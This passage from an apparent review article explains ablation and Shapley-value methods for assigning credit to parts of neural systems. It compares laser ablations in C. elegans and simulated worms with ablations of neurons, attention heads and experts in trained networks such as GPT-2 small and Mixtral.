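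Ablating every pair of neurons takes much more compute, and larger models have far more pairs. The connections between neurons could narrow the search. Richard Wang's method scores every possible connection in GPT-2 small from its weights in 15 seconds. It finds 140,927 pairs in which one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction are aligned much more closely than chance would predict. Ablating only those pairs would take about 47 minutes.

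A search guided by connections would still miss some substitutes. Two neurons in the same layer can't receive each other's output, and two neurons that do the same job in parallel don't need to be connected. Finding those pairs requires testing them directly or choosing combinations without regard to how the neurons are connected.

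## Dividing credit across many ablations

Gong and colleagues measured how much a head's effect grows after a particular set of heads is removed, but they had to choose that set first. Another approach is to remove many combinations and give each part a score averaged over all of them. The usual score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members.

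### The Shapley value

Let $v(S)$ be a system's performance when only the parts in the set $S$ are intact. Start with every part removed, restore the parts one at a time, and credit each part with the change in performance when it returns. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ orders in which $n$ parts could return:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

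Here $R$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^R$ is the set of parts that return before part $i$.

Two parts can return in two orders. If either part suffices, the first to return gains 1 and the second gains 0. If both are needed, the gains are reversed. Each part returns first in one of the two orders, so its value is ½ in both cases. The table gives the values for the five cases in the earlier table of losses.

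| Relation between A and B | $\phi_A$ | $\phi_B$ | $I_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B is idle until A fails, then replaces 70% of its work | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.7 |
| B does harm unless A holds it back | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Parts that can substitute for each other rank at the bottom when removed one at a time, but here they get as much credit as two parts that are both needed. But the kind of dependence can't be determined from the value alone. A scores ½ even in the last row, where it only restrains B. Researchers therefore need to report an interaction alongside the values.

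The value can also be calculated from ablation losses, by dividing every interaction equally among the parts involved:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I_T}{|T|}$$

For two parts, this gives $\phi_A = L_A + \tfrac{1}{2} I_{AB}$. A single ablation measures only $L_A$, which can be much smaller than $\phi_A$. For example, removing any one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised the average loss per token by at most 0.033, while removing all four raised it by 11.4. If these four are the only parts under study, each has a Shapley value of about 2.85, more than 80 times the effect of removing it alone.

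Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four rules that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The values add up to the performance that the parts produce together.
- Two parts that make the same difference to every combination get the same value.
- A part that makes no difference to any combination gets zero.
- If a researcher adds two scores, such as the numbers of right answers on two tests, a part's value for the total is the sum of its values for each.

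In the first three rows of the table, A and B are interchangeable and together produce a performance of 1, so the first two rules are enough to give each a value of ½. The rules divide credit fairly, but the resulting values need not show how the parts work together.

### Chemotaxis in the worm

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, calculated Shapley values from laser ablations in living worms. They used data from a 1991 chemotaxis study by Bargmann and Horvitz, separate from their work on the dauer larva. The ablations covered eight classes of sensory neuron, each a left-right pair: ADF, ADL, ASE, ASG, ASH, ASI, ASJ and ASK. The worms then crawled on a plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other. Their score was the number of arrivals at the attractant minus the number at the control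 spot.

Eight classes form 256 combinations, including the intact worm, and the experiments had covered 31. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a regression model to those 31, used it to predict scores for all 256, and calculated the values from the predictions. To check the model, they left out each tested combination in turn and predicted its score from the others. These predictions explained 65 to 80% of the variance, depending on the attractant.

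ASE contributed most for all four attractants (serotonin, chloride, cAMP and biotin). For serotonin, credit was spread most evenly across the neurons. ASH had a negative value, so worms did better without it on average across all the combinations.

Kaufman and colleagues also calculated interactions. They treated two classes as a single part, found its Shapley value, and subtracted the value of each class when the other is missing. This measures gains from adding parts, so substitutes have a negative interaction here and a positive one in the table above. ASE and ASH had a negative interaction for every attractant except chloride. The researchers concluded that each class suppresses the other's contribution, although overlapping functions could also produce a negative score. Suppression is more plausible here because ASH's value is negative and other experiments show that ASH helps worms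 avoid toxic chemicals.

These values depend mostly on predicted scores. Each is a weighted average of 128 comparisons between a combination that includes the class and the same combination without it. The 31 tested combinations can supply both sides of at most 15 comparisons, so at least 113 depend on a predicted score. Killing one class in an otherwise intact worm has a weight of one eighth in that class's value, and so does sparing it when the other seven are dead. Testing both for every class, along with the intact worm and the worm with all eight classes dead, would take 18 experiments and could determine a quarter of every value.

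Kaufman and colleagues argue that prediction errors tend to cancel in the average if the model is unbiased. Leaving out one tested combination at a time can't show that the model is unbiased for combinations unlike any in the data. If the model misjudges what ASH does in worms that have lost five or six other classes, the same mistake will enter many comparisons, and averaging won't remove it.

The result for ASE is the most secure, because Bargmann and Horvitz drew the same conclusion directly from the ablations. The negative value of ASH has some support from the avoidance experiments. The even spread of credit for serotonin depends more on the model. So does the claim, contrary to Bargmann and Horvitz, that the worm processes chloride quite differently from cAMP and biotin. Testing more of the missing combinations with chloride would be a good way to check this claim.

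Compensation is also a problem for Shapley values. In the starvation experiments, silencing AWC and ASI throughout development would give each class half the credit for the effect of hunger. Silencing them only during the test would give AWC all of it, assuming that silencing both also abolishes the effect.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

In an artificial network, researchers can test the missing combinations of ablations instead of predicting their effects. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, versus 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection alone, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

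The two methods gave different results for which neuron was most important and which were harmful. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most damage, but neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, even though removing it did almost no damage. Performance improved when neuron 4 or −5 was removed, but the neuron with a clearly negative Shapley value was −4.

Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections was harmless. Neuron 0 represents the choice to do nothing. Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the input from −4 as well restores normal play.

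This is the last row of the table, with the self-connection as A and the input from −4 as B. As in the table, the self-connection had a high positive Shapley value and the input had a negative one. Cutting the input alone changed nothing, so a negative Shapley value doesn't mean that removing the part will improve the intact system.

Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that single ablations gave biased results, but the two rankings measure different things. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network has almost no effect, so nearly all of its value must come from its effect in networks that have already lost other neurons. The self-connection doesn't fully explain why neuron 0 matters in those networks, since removing the whole neuron also removes the input that would make it overactive.

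The researchers also measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between neurons' activities. These changes tracked the damage from single ablations but not the Shapley values, as expected if Shapley values mostly describe more heavily damaged networks. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues later found, in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), that a unit's activity can also be a poor guide to its contribution, because later parts of the network transform its signal.

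### Sampling in larger networks

Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of units, so in larger networks researchers estimate them from random orders of removal. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, replacing each removed filter's output with its average. They saved time by skipping networks too damaged to classify images, because restoring one more filter to them rarely helps. They also stopped sampling a filter once they could tell whether it belonged in the top 100. On a smaller network, each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster.

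Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance for four particular classes, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class impaired recognition of that class more than removing those ranked highest by single ablation. This supports using Shapley values to choose groups of filters to remove, but it doesn't measure how much the two methods differ in how they rank individual filters.

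Unlike the input from neuron −4, filters with negative values can be worth removing. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that identified gender from photographs and removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. The network's accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model with 256 experts. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Each order can require 256 evaluations, which works out to about three seconds per evaluation. At that speed, an ordinary ablation ranking, which tests each expert once, would take about 13 minutes.

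Dixit and colleagues calculated the values on simple arithmetic and then tested the ranking on word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one of the highest-ranked. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. They acknowledge that individual values can't show whether two units have overlapping functions, and suggest measuring interactions between pairs.

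Even 1,000 orders may leave much of such a ranking uncertain. The model averaged 87.8% across the original tasks, so the average expert's value can't exceed about 0.34 percentage points. If the effect of restoring an expert typically varied by 10 points from one order to another, the standard error of its value would be 0.32 points. The few experts with very large values would then stand out, but the order of most others would remain unclear.

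### Estimating effects from random groups

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduced the number of evaluations by assuming that only a few attention heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured accuracy each time, and fitted

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij} x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

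where $y_i$ is the accuracy in test $i$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was ablated in that test and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of ablating head $j$. The error $\varepsilon_i$ includes any interactions. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes small effects to zero.

In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this method found the heads for a task about as well as searches that ablate every head separately, with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. But in preliminary experiments, models that kept the heads for a task and lost most of the others performed it poorly, so those heads were not sufficient for the task.

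Agreement with the separate ablations doesn't show that the method can find substitutes. Suppose a researcher ablates each of two parts, A and B, independently with probability $p$. If either part suffices, ablating A matters only when B is also ablated, so its average effect is $p$. If both are needed, ablating A matters only when B is intact, so its average effect is $1-p$. With $p = 0.1$, the substitutes score 0.1 each and the two needed parts score 0.9 each, although all four have a Shapley value of ½. Lasso could then drop the substitutes.

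In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate interactions instead of treating them as error. They ablate random subsets, fit a set of decision trees to the results, and calculate the interactions from the trees. When they applied this method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering test, interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them prune more heads than a purely additive Lasso model did.

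The method depends on large groups of interacting parts usually containing smaller groups that also interact. Butler and colleagues found this pattern for words and image patches. It would also hold for three parts that can each fully substitute for the others, since with half the parts missing at random, each substitute is the only one left in a quarter of the trials where it is intact. But the pattern fails for the lamp that lights when an odd number of its three switches are on. Averaged over random settings, no single switch or pair of switches has any effect, so the trees have little evidence from which to find the three-way interaction.

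### Damaged systems, replacement values and the choice of parts

The Shapley value averages the effect of removing a part across models with different numbers of other parts intact, giving each number equal weight. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the ordinary single ablation, which leaves all the other heads intact, gets only 1/144 of the weight. Half the weight goes to models that have already lost at least half of the other heads. Nobody uses such models, and their later layers may receive inputs unlike those in training.

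*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises a similar concern about animals, since perturbing a brain may force it into a state that never occurs naturally. The review also suggests perturbing several places at once to assess causes more rigorously, but each additional removal can take the system further from normal operation.

The choice of measure can reduce the problem. A badly damaged classifier's accuracy stays near its floor whichever filter is restored, so such networks contribute little to Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values. A logit margin has no floor, and in the name-completion task it kept changing even after GPT-2 small had lost the whole circuit, because the remaining heads shifted its output towards the wrong name. Shapley values based on the margin would include such effects.

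Averaging over combinations doesn't settle which replacement value to use either. In the earlier example with the constant unit A, the landmark unit B and the language unit C, the loss from removing several units is exactly the sum of their single-ablation losses. Each unit's Shapley value therefore equals its single-ablation loss, and A still ranks first under zero ablation and last under mean ablation.

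The values also depend on which parts the researcher includes. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the name-completion circuit, using mean ablation and leaving the model's other heads intact. With the other nine ablated, restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 raised the margin by 0.467. When they expanded the list to 26 heads and ablated the other 25, restoring head 8.6 raised the margin by only 0.017. Each gain is one of the terms averaged to give the head's Shapley value for that list. A value describes a part's role among the listed parts, so values from different lists are not directly comparable.

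### Essential parts and shared credit

An essential part can have a Shapley value well below the full performance. Kaufman and colleagues also studied five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light, for which they had results on 21 of the 32 combinations. They approximated survival, relative to normal cells, as

$$F = e\,(0.26d + 0.17c + 0.12a + 0.20cd + 0.15ad + 0.10ac)$$

where each letter is 1 if a gene is intact and 0 if it is missing: $a$ is *ELG1*, $c$ is *RAD24*, $d$ is *REV3* and $e$ is *RAD18*. The fifth gene contributed too little to appear. Removing *RAD18* alone reduces $F$ from 1 to 0. But dividing each term equally among its genes gives *RAD18* a value of only 0.425, because it shares the credit with genes that can't contribute without it.

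Parts that aren't essential can also deserve credit. *Lost in translation* describes factors in complex systems that are necessary parts of a sufficient set, even though another set could replace it. Suppose A and B form one pathway, C and D form another, and either pathway is enough. The system still works after losing any one part, and restoring only one part to an empty system doesn't make it work. Neither single-part test therefore detects any of the four, although each has a Shapley value of ¼.

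Two groups of units can receive nearly equal credit even when one contributes far more in the intact system. If GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups are treated as two parts, each group's Shapley value is the loss from removing that group alone plus half of their interaction of +0.72. The losses that Gong and colleagues measured give almost equal values, 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. Yet in the intact model, the name movers' direct contribution to the margin is more than four times that of the backups. The similar Shapley values would help a developer who wants to weaken the behaviour by removing both groups, but they would mislead a researcher asking which heads normally contribute most.

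## Whether findings in the worm carry over to trained networks

Ablation runs into many of the same difficulties in worms and in trained networks, but a result in one doesn't necessarily predict a result in the other. It could do so in three ways. A particular neuron, such as AVA, might have a counterpart in a trained network that matters in the same way. The statistics might carry over, so that if 7% of the worm's neurons are individually essential in a simulation, about 7% of a network's units should be too. Or ablation might succeed and fail for the same reasons in both, so that a mistake found in one is a reason to check for it in the other.

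No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ablated the worm and a trained network in the same way and compared the results. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It searches simulations of the fruit fly's nervous system for the smallest set of neurons that can still perform a task. It cites both the control analysis of the worm and automated searches for circuits in artificial networks, but does not compare their results. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) discusses the worm's connectome and AI interpretability together, and argues that both fields lack a theory of how structure produces function.

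### Counterparts of particular neurons

AVA has much the same role in every worm. If similar tasks lead different systems to similar solutions, a network trained to control a crawling body might develop a counterpart to AVA, a unit with the same role. If a unit's role also determines what happens when it is missing, the effect of removing AVA from a worm would predict the effect of removing its counterpart from the network.

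Applying findings from the worm to trained networks relies on a weak assumption that similar tasks produce similar parts, which can fail even between two species of nematode. Columbia University's *What makes a killer?* describes the neuron FLP, which responds to touch. In *C. elegans*, FLP signals to a neuron that prompts backward movement. In the predatory nematode *Pristionchus pacificus*, FLP has a shorter fibre and signals to a neuron that promotes forward movement, which may help the worm attack prey it bumps into. The effect of killing FLP in one species would therefore be a poor guide to its role in the other.

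Networks trained separately on the same task also differ in their individual units. Barrett and colleagues cite a comparison of networks that differed only in their random starting points, in which individual units did not match, although groups of units represented overlapping sets of directions. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ablated each first-layer unit in turn. On average, recognition of 1 and 4 depended heavily on a few units, while recognition of 2 was spread more evenly. Individual networks often departed from this pattern.

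Units in one network might still have counterparts in another if researchers match them by what they do rather than where they are. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, tried this with a network that steers a metal loop along a curved wire. They trained it from scratch five times, divided one layer into ten groups of neurons, and recorded how zeroing each group changed the steering on 24 images. Clustering the 50 ablations by their effects gave six types, each appearing in at least four of the five networks.

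This match may be weak evidence of what the networks learned. Each ablation shifted the steering in one direction regardless of the image. The steering consisted of a sideways movement and a rotation, so an ablation could do little except push each to the left or right. Almost any five networks might therefore yield matching types. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks would show whether training contributed to the match.

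Matching by function works for some units, such as the induction heads that researchers have found in many language models. But they identified those heads by studying the models, not the worm. Nobody seems to have proposed a counterpart of AVA in a trained network.

A trained network may also have no single unit that matches a worm neuron, because it can represent something as a direction that involves many neurons. The worm is more like a network in this respect than it seems. Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2014), in *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics*, simulated how the worm's 279 connected neurons respond to a touch on the tail. Two patterns of joint activity made up 99% of the signal in the motor neurons for forward movement. Single neurons, though natural targets for a laser, may therefore not be the best units for describing what the worm's nervous system computes.

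### Simulated worms

Simulated worms fall between real worms and trained networks. Their neurons are designed to correspond to real ones, but the connectome doesn't specify the strengths of the connections, so researchers have to assume them or find them by a process like training.

In *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* (2022), Chen, Feng and colleagues simulated klinotaxis, in which a worm gradually curves towards a higher concentration of salt. They connected the salt-sensing neurons ASEL and ASER, 12 pairs of interneurons and the SMB motor neurons according to the connectome. They then set 463 unknown parameters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best. Of 300 models, 108 succeeded. Chen and colleagues ablated neurons in ten of these and compared the results with earlier laser experiments.

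| Neurons removed | Simulated worms | Living worms |
|---|---|---|
| ASER | Unstable defects | Major role |
| ASEL | Slight loss | Contributes but not required |
| AIZ (both) | Severe loss | Severe loss |
| AIY (both) | Slight loss | No severe loss |
| AIB (both) | Little in some models, serious in others | Clear loss, varying widely between worms |
| RIV (both) | Severe loss | No severe loss |

The AIB result is the most relevant to trained networks. All ten models had the same wiring and performed the task, yet some depended on AIB and others hardly did. The wiring diagram therefore did not determine whether AIB was essential. Chen and colleagues liken this to the variation between living worms, but the cause may be different, since living worms' scores also vary because their behaviour is noisy.

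The mismatch for RIV arose because the model's only motor neurons are the SMB neurons, which become unbalanced when RIV is removed. In a real worm, several classes of motor neuron control the head. A simplified model can therefore make a part look essential by leaving out the alternatives that would make it dispensable.

The simulation also showed that removing AIYR alone clearly impaired klinotaxis, but removing it together with its left partner, AIYL, did little harm. Experiments that remove whole classes of neurons would miss this effect.

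Chen and colleagues found that a randomly wired network with the same number of connections could also learn klinotaxis, so success at the task is no evidence that a model works like the worm. The agreement between ablations in the model and in the worm is better evidence. Ablating the random network in the same way would show how much of that agreement depends on the real wiring.

Simulations have also given conflicting answers about AVA. Kunert and colleagues found that removing AVB destroyed the two activity patterns associated with forward movement, while removing AVA distorted them but left them dominant. They took this as support for their model because it matched the conventional account of the two classes. But Rakowski and colleagues had found that killing AVA shortened forward runs by more than 90%.

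Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, added muscles, a body and feedback from the body's movement to a similar model. They simulated 20 combinations of touch and ablation that earlier researchers had tested in living worms, and the simulation qualitatively matched the worms' behavior in 19. The simulation also predicted that worms without AVA would respond to a gentle touch on the tail by moving forward slowly or even backing up.

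Simulated worms moved at an average of 142 micrometres per second when intact and 13 without the AVA neurons. Researchers tested this prediction by using light to kill AVA in living worms. These worms averaged 19 micrometres per second, and 16 of the 26 tested moved backwards for at least a second. The controls were ordinary worms rather than mock-treated worms of the same strain, so the strain or the procedure may account for some of the difference, though probably not most of it, because the difference is so large.

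In the simulation, removing AVD alone did more damage to the response to a touch near the head than removing both AVA and AVD. This is hard to reconcile with the classic result in living worms, where losing both classes of neuron is worse than losing either. A simulation that predicts the effects of single ablations well may still be unreliable for double ones.

*explanatory power of c elegans neural models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether studying only the dynamics of such a model is worthwhile when the connectome is so uncertain. The best answer to this doubt is to test a new prediction in living worms, as Kim, Florman and colleagues did, because the result does not depend on the connectome being right.

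### Comparing the percentages

The argument that statistics carry over has three premises:

1. Evolution and training both improve the performance of a whole system without designing each part.
2. Systems produced in this way tend to have similar proportions of dispensable parts and of pairs that matter only together.
3. The figures from the worm and from networks measure the same proportions.

One comparison seems to support the idea that findings in the worm carry over to trained networks. In *Synthetic ablations*, 259 of 279 neurons, or 93%, were individually dispensable. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, 88 of 96 attention heads, or 92%, made no significant difference when removed one at a time.

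The agreement is almost certainly a coincidence. The worm figure counts neurons whose loss leaves the number of controllable muscles unchanged, even if control becomes weaker. The figure for the translator depends on a significance test, so a larger set of test sentences would probably have revealed more heads with an effect. The figures for other networks are very different. Meyes and colleagues found that in one of the digit networks, only four of the 20 first-layer units could be removed with almost no effect, and removing the most important one lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points.

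Pairs are even harder to compare. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied three language models on questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the simpler question, such as who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

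| System | Pairs tested | Pairs whose joint effect departs from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Worm's wiring diagram | 38,781 | 62 (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 726 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 726 | 7 (1.0%) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 660 | 11 (1.7%) |

Interacting pairs look rare in all four rows, but for different reasons. The worm simulation covered every pair, while Yavuz tested only neurons chosen for their effects, mostly individual ones, which tends to exclude perfect backups. Yavuz also counted an interaction only if it was at least three times the numerical noise, a threshold that could be as high as 1.5 logits. At 1.5 logits, the interaction of 0.72 between GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups would not have counted.

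The measure used in the worm is also all-or-nothing, while Yavuz's interactions are graded. This difference matters in Yavuz's data, which also include an all-or-nothing measure of whether the model comes to prefer the wrong answer. Across the three models, changing all 12 neurons had this effect in 28 cases. In six of them, the smallest subset that had the effect contained two neurons. Neither neuron changed the preferred answer alone, so by this measure they form a synthetic essential pair.

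Such pairs can exist without any interaction in the graded measure, like the two heads that each contributed 2 to a margin of 3. Their number depends largely on how close the system is to the threshold. This is also true of the worm, where most of the 57 synthetic essential pairs come from one region with a single spare signal, and none kept that status on a revised wiring diagram. The total of 57 reflects the spare capacity in one version of the diagram, so there is no reason to expect a similar number in a language model.

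Yavuz also found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This is closer to the opposite of redundancy, because if disturbing either subset changes the answer, the model depends on both. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They occurred in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4 and in four of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

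The choice of pairs to test can matter as much as the choice of measure. In a simulated fly walking circuit of 148 neurons, Mahdavi and colleagues found one pair with an interaction of −0.89, close to the −1 expected when both parts are needed. Twenty-four random pairs had interactions of exactly zero. A researcher who tested only the random pairs would have concluded that the neurons act independently.

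Structural controllability, the measure used for the worm, would be useless for comparing it with most trained networks, because it considers only which connections exist. In an ordinary layer of a trained network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so all the neurons in the layer would get the same score. A graded measure of behaviour would allow a fairer comparison, but experimenters have tested very few pairs of neurons in living worms, and they did not choose those pairs at random.

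Even if worms and networks were measured the same way, the percentages would probably differ, because evolution and training select for different things. A worm has to survive hunger, crowding and predators, so a neuron that is dispensable for one behaviour may persist because another behaviour depends on it. A network is usually trained to improve one score. Some training methods also encourage redundancy. Lillian and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random units during training, so their network had to learn to work without any particular unit. Many parts may be individually dispensable in both worms and networks, but that claim is too vague to predict much about any particular network.

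### Sharing the method's failures

The case for shared failures is stronger because it doesn't require the two systems to have similar parts or similar proportions of them. An ablation experiment needs only a system with removable parts and a measure of what the system does, and interactions between parts are calculated the same way in both systems. If two parts can each do a job, removing one will mislead an experimenter in either system. Both systems contain parts that can substitute for each other. In the worm, AFD and ASI can each sustain cold-seeking at higher temperatures, and in GPT-2 small, backup heads partly replace the name movers.

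In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested ablation on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting.

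Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who didn't know how the chip works might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed. Inferring a transistor's role from that would be a mistake, and removing more transistors at once would not correct it, because the mistake does not depend on redundancy. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would mean more if the processor repeated a single operation, though they say that isolating one function in a brain is extremely difficult. Mahdavi and colleagues found a related problem in the fly. When they changed only the task, the smallest sufficient sets they found had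 155 and 149 neurons, but shared only three of the 11 neurons that the search could keep or remove.

The chip is designed and deterministic, unlike a worm, and nobody trained it, unlike a language model. The same mistake is possible in all three, which suggests that it comes from the method. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can record and ablate everything in a trained network and still struggle to explain how it works, so better access to the worm's neurons would not be enough either.

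The main objection is that the same result can have different causes in the two systems, so a remedy that works in one may not work in the other. A neuron killed in a larva may look dispensable because the worm adjusted as it grew, while an attention head may look dispensable because the network compensates within a single run. Silencing the neuron briefly could reveal its role in the worm, but the same approach would not help with the head because ablation in a network is already immediate.

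This objection is right about remedies, but researchers can reproduce something like the worm's slower adjustment by retraining a damaged network. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. After one pass through the training data, the network was within 1 percentage point of its original accuracy. After they repeated this until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, it was still within 4 points.

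Testing an ablated network before and after retraining would be similar to comparing acute and chronic silencing in the worm. The similarity is imperfect because retraining uses the original examples and directly corrects the network's errors, and nothing suggests that a growing worm repairs itself this way.

Some checks that are easy in a network are not available in the worm. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B a choice of two capitals for each country and zeroed 12 neurons. This lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, and the same 12 neurons also mattered for new questions. However, replacing their activity with its values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular country, although by the usual standards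 they had looked important for knowing capitals.

Killing or silencing a worm neuron resembles zero ablation. The usual methods cannot keep the neuron at its normal average activity while removing whatever it signals about the current stimulus. Some worm neurons that appear to carry a signal may therefore only provide steady activity that keeps other neurons responsive. The choice of ablation method does not always matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the neurons for one domain of knowledge harmed that domain more than ablating the neurons for another did, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from a different input. Worm researchers cannot easily run the same check, because it requires repeating the ablation with each replacement.

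Worms and networks also differ in how noisy they are. Worms behave differently from one test to the next, so experimenters need many animals to detect a small effect and can easily mistake a neuron with a small effect for a dispensable one. A network run twice on the same input should give nearly the same output, though rounding errors can still hide small interactions, as they did in Yavuz's study.

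These differences make networks good for testing the methods used on worms. So far, lesion methods have mostly been carried over from neuroscience to machine learning, as in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025). Barrett and colleagues suggest using trained networks as model systems for developing methods of analysis, and Jonas and Kording recommend validating such methods on systems whose workings are known. A researcher could ablate every pair of attention heads in a small language model, then keep only the results for ten pairs chosen from the connections between heads, and add as much noise as a typical worm experiment contains. Comparing the conclusions from those ten pairs with the full results would show how often the selective experiments done on worms are likely to mislead.
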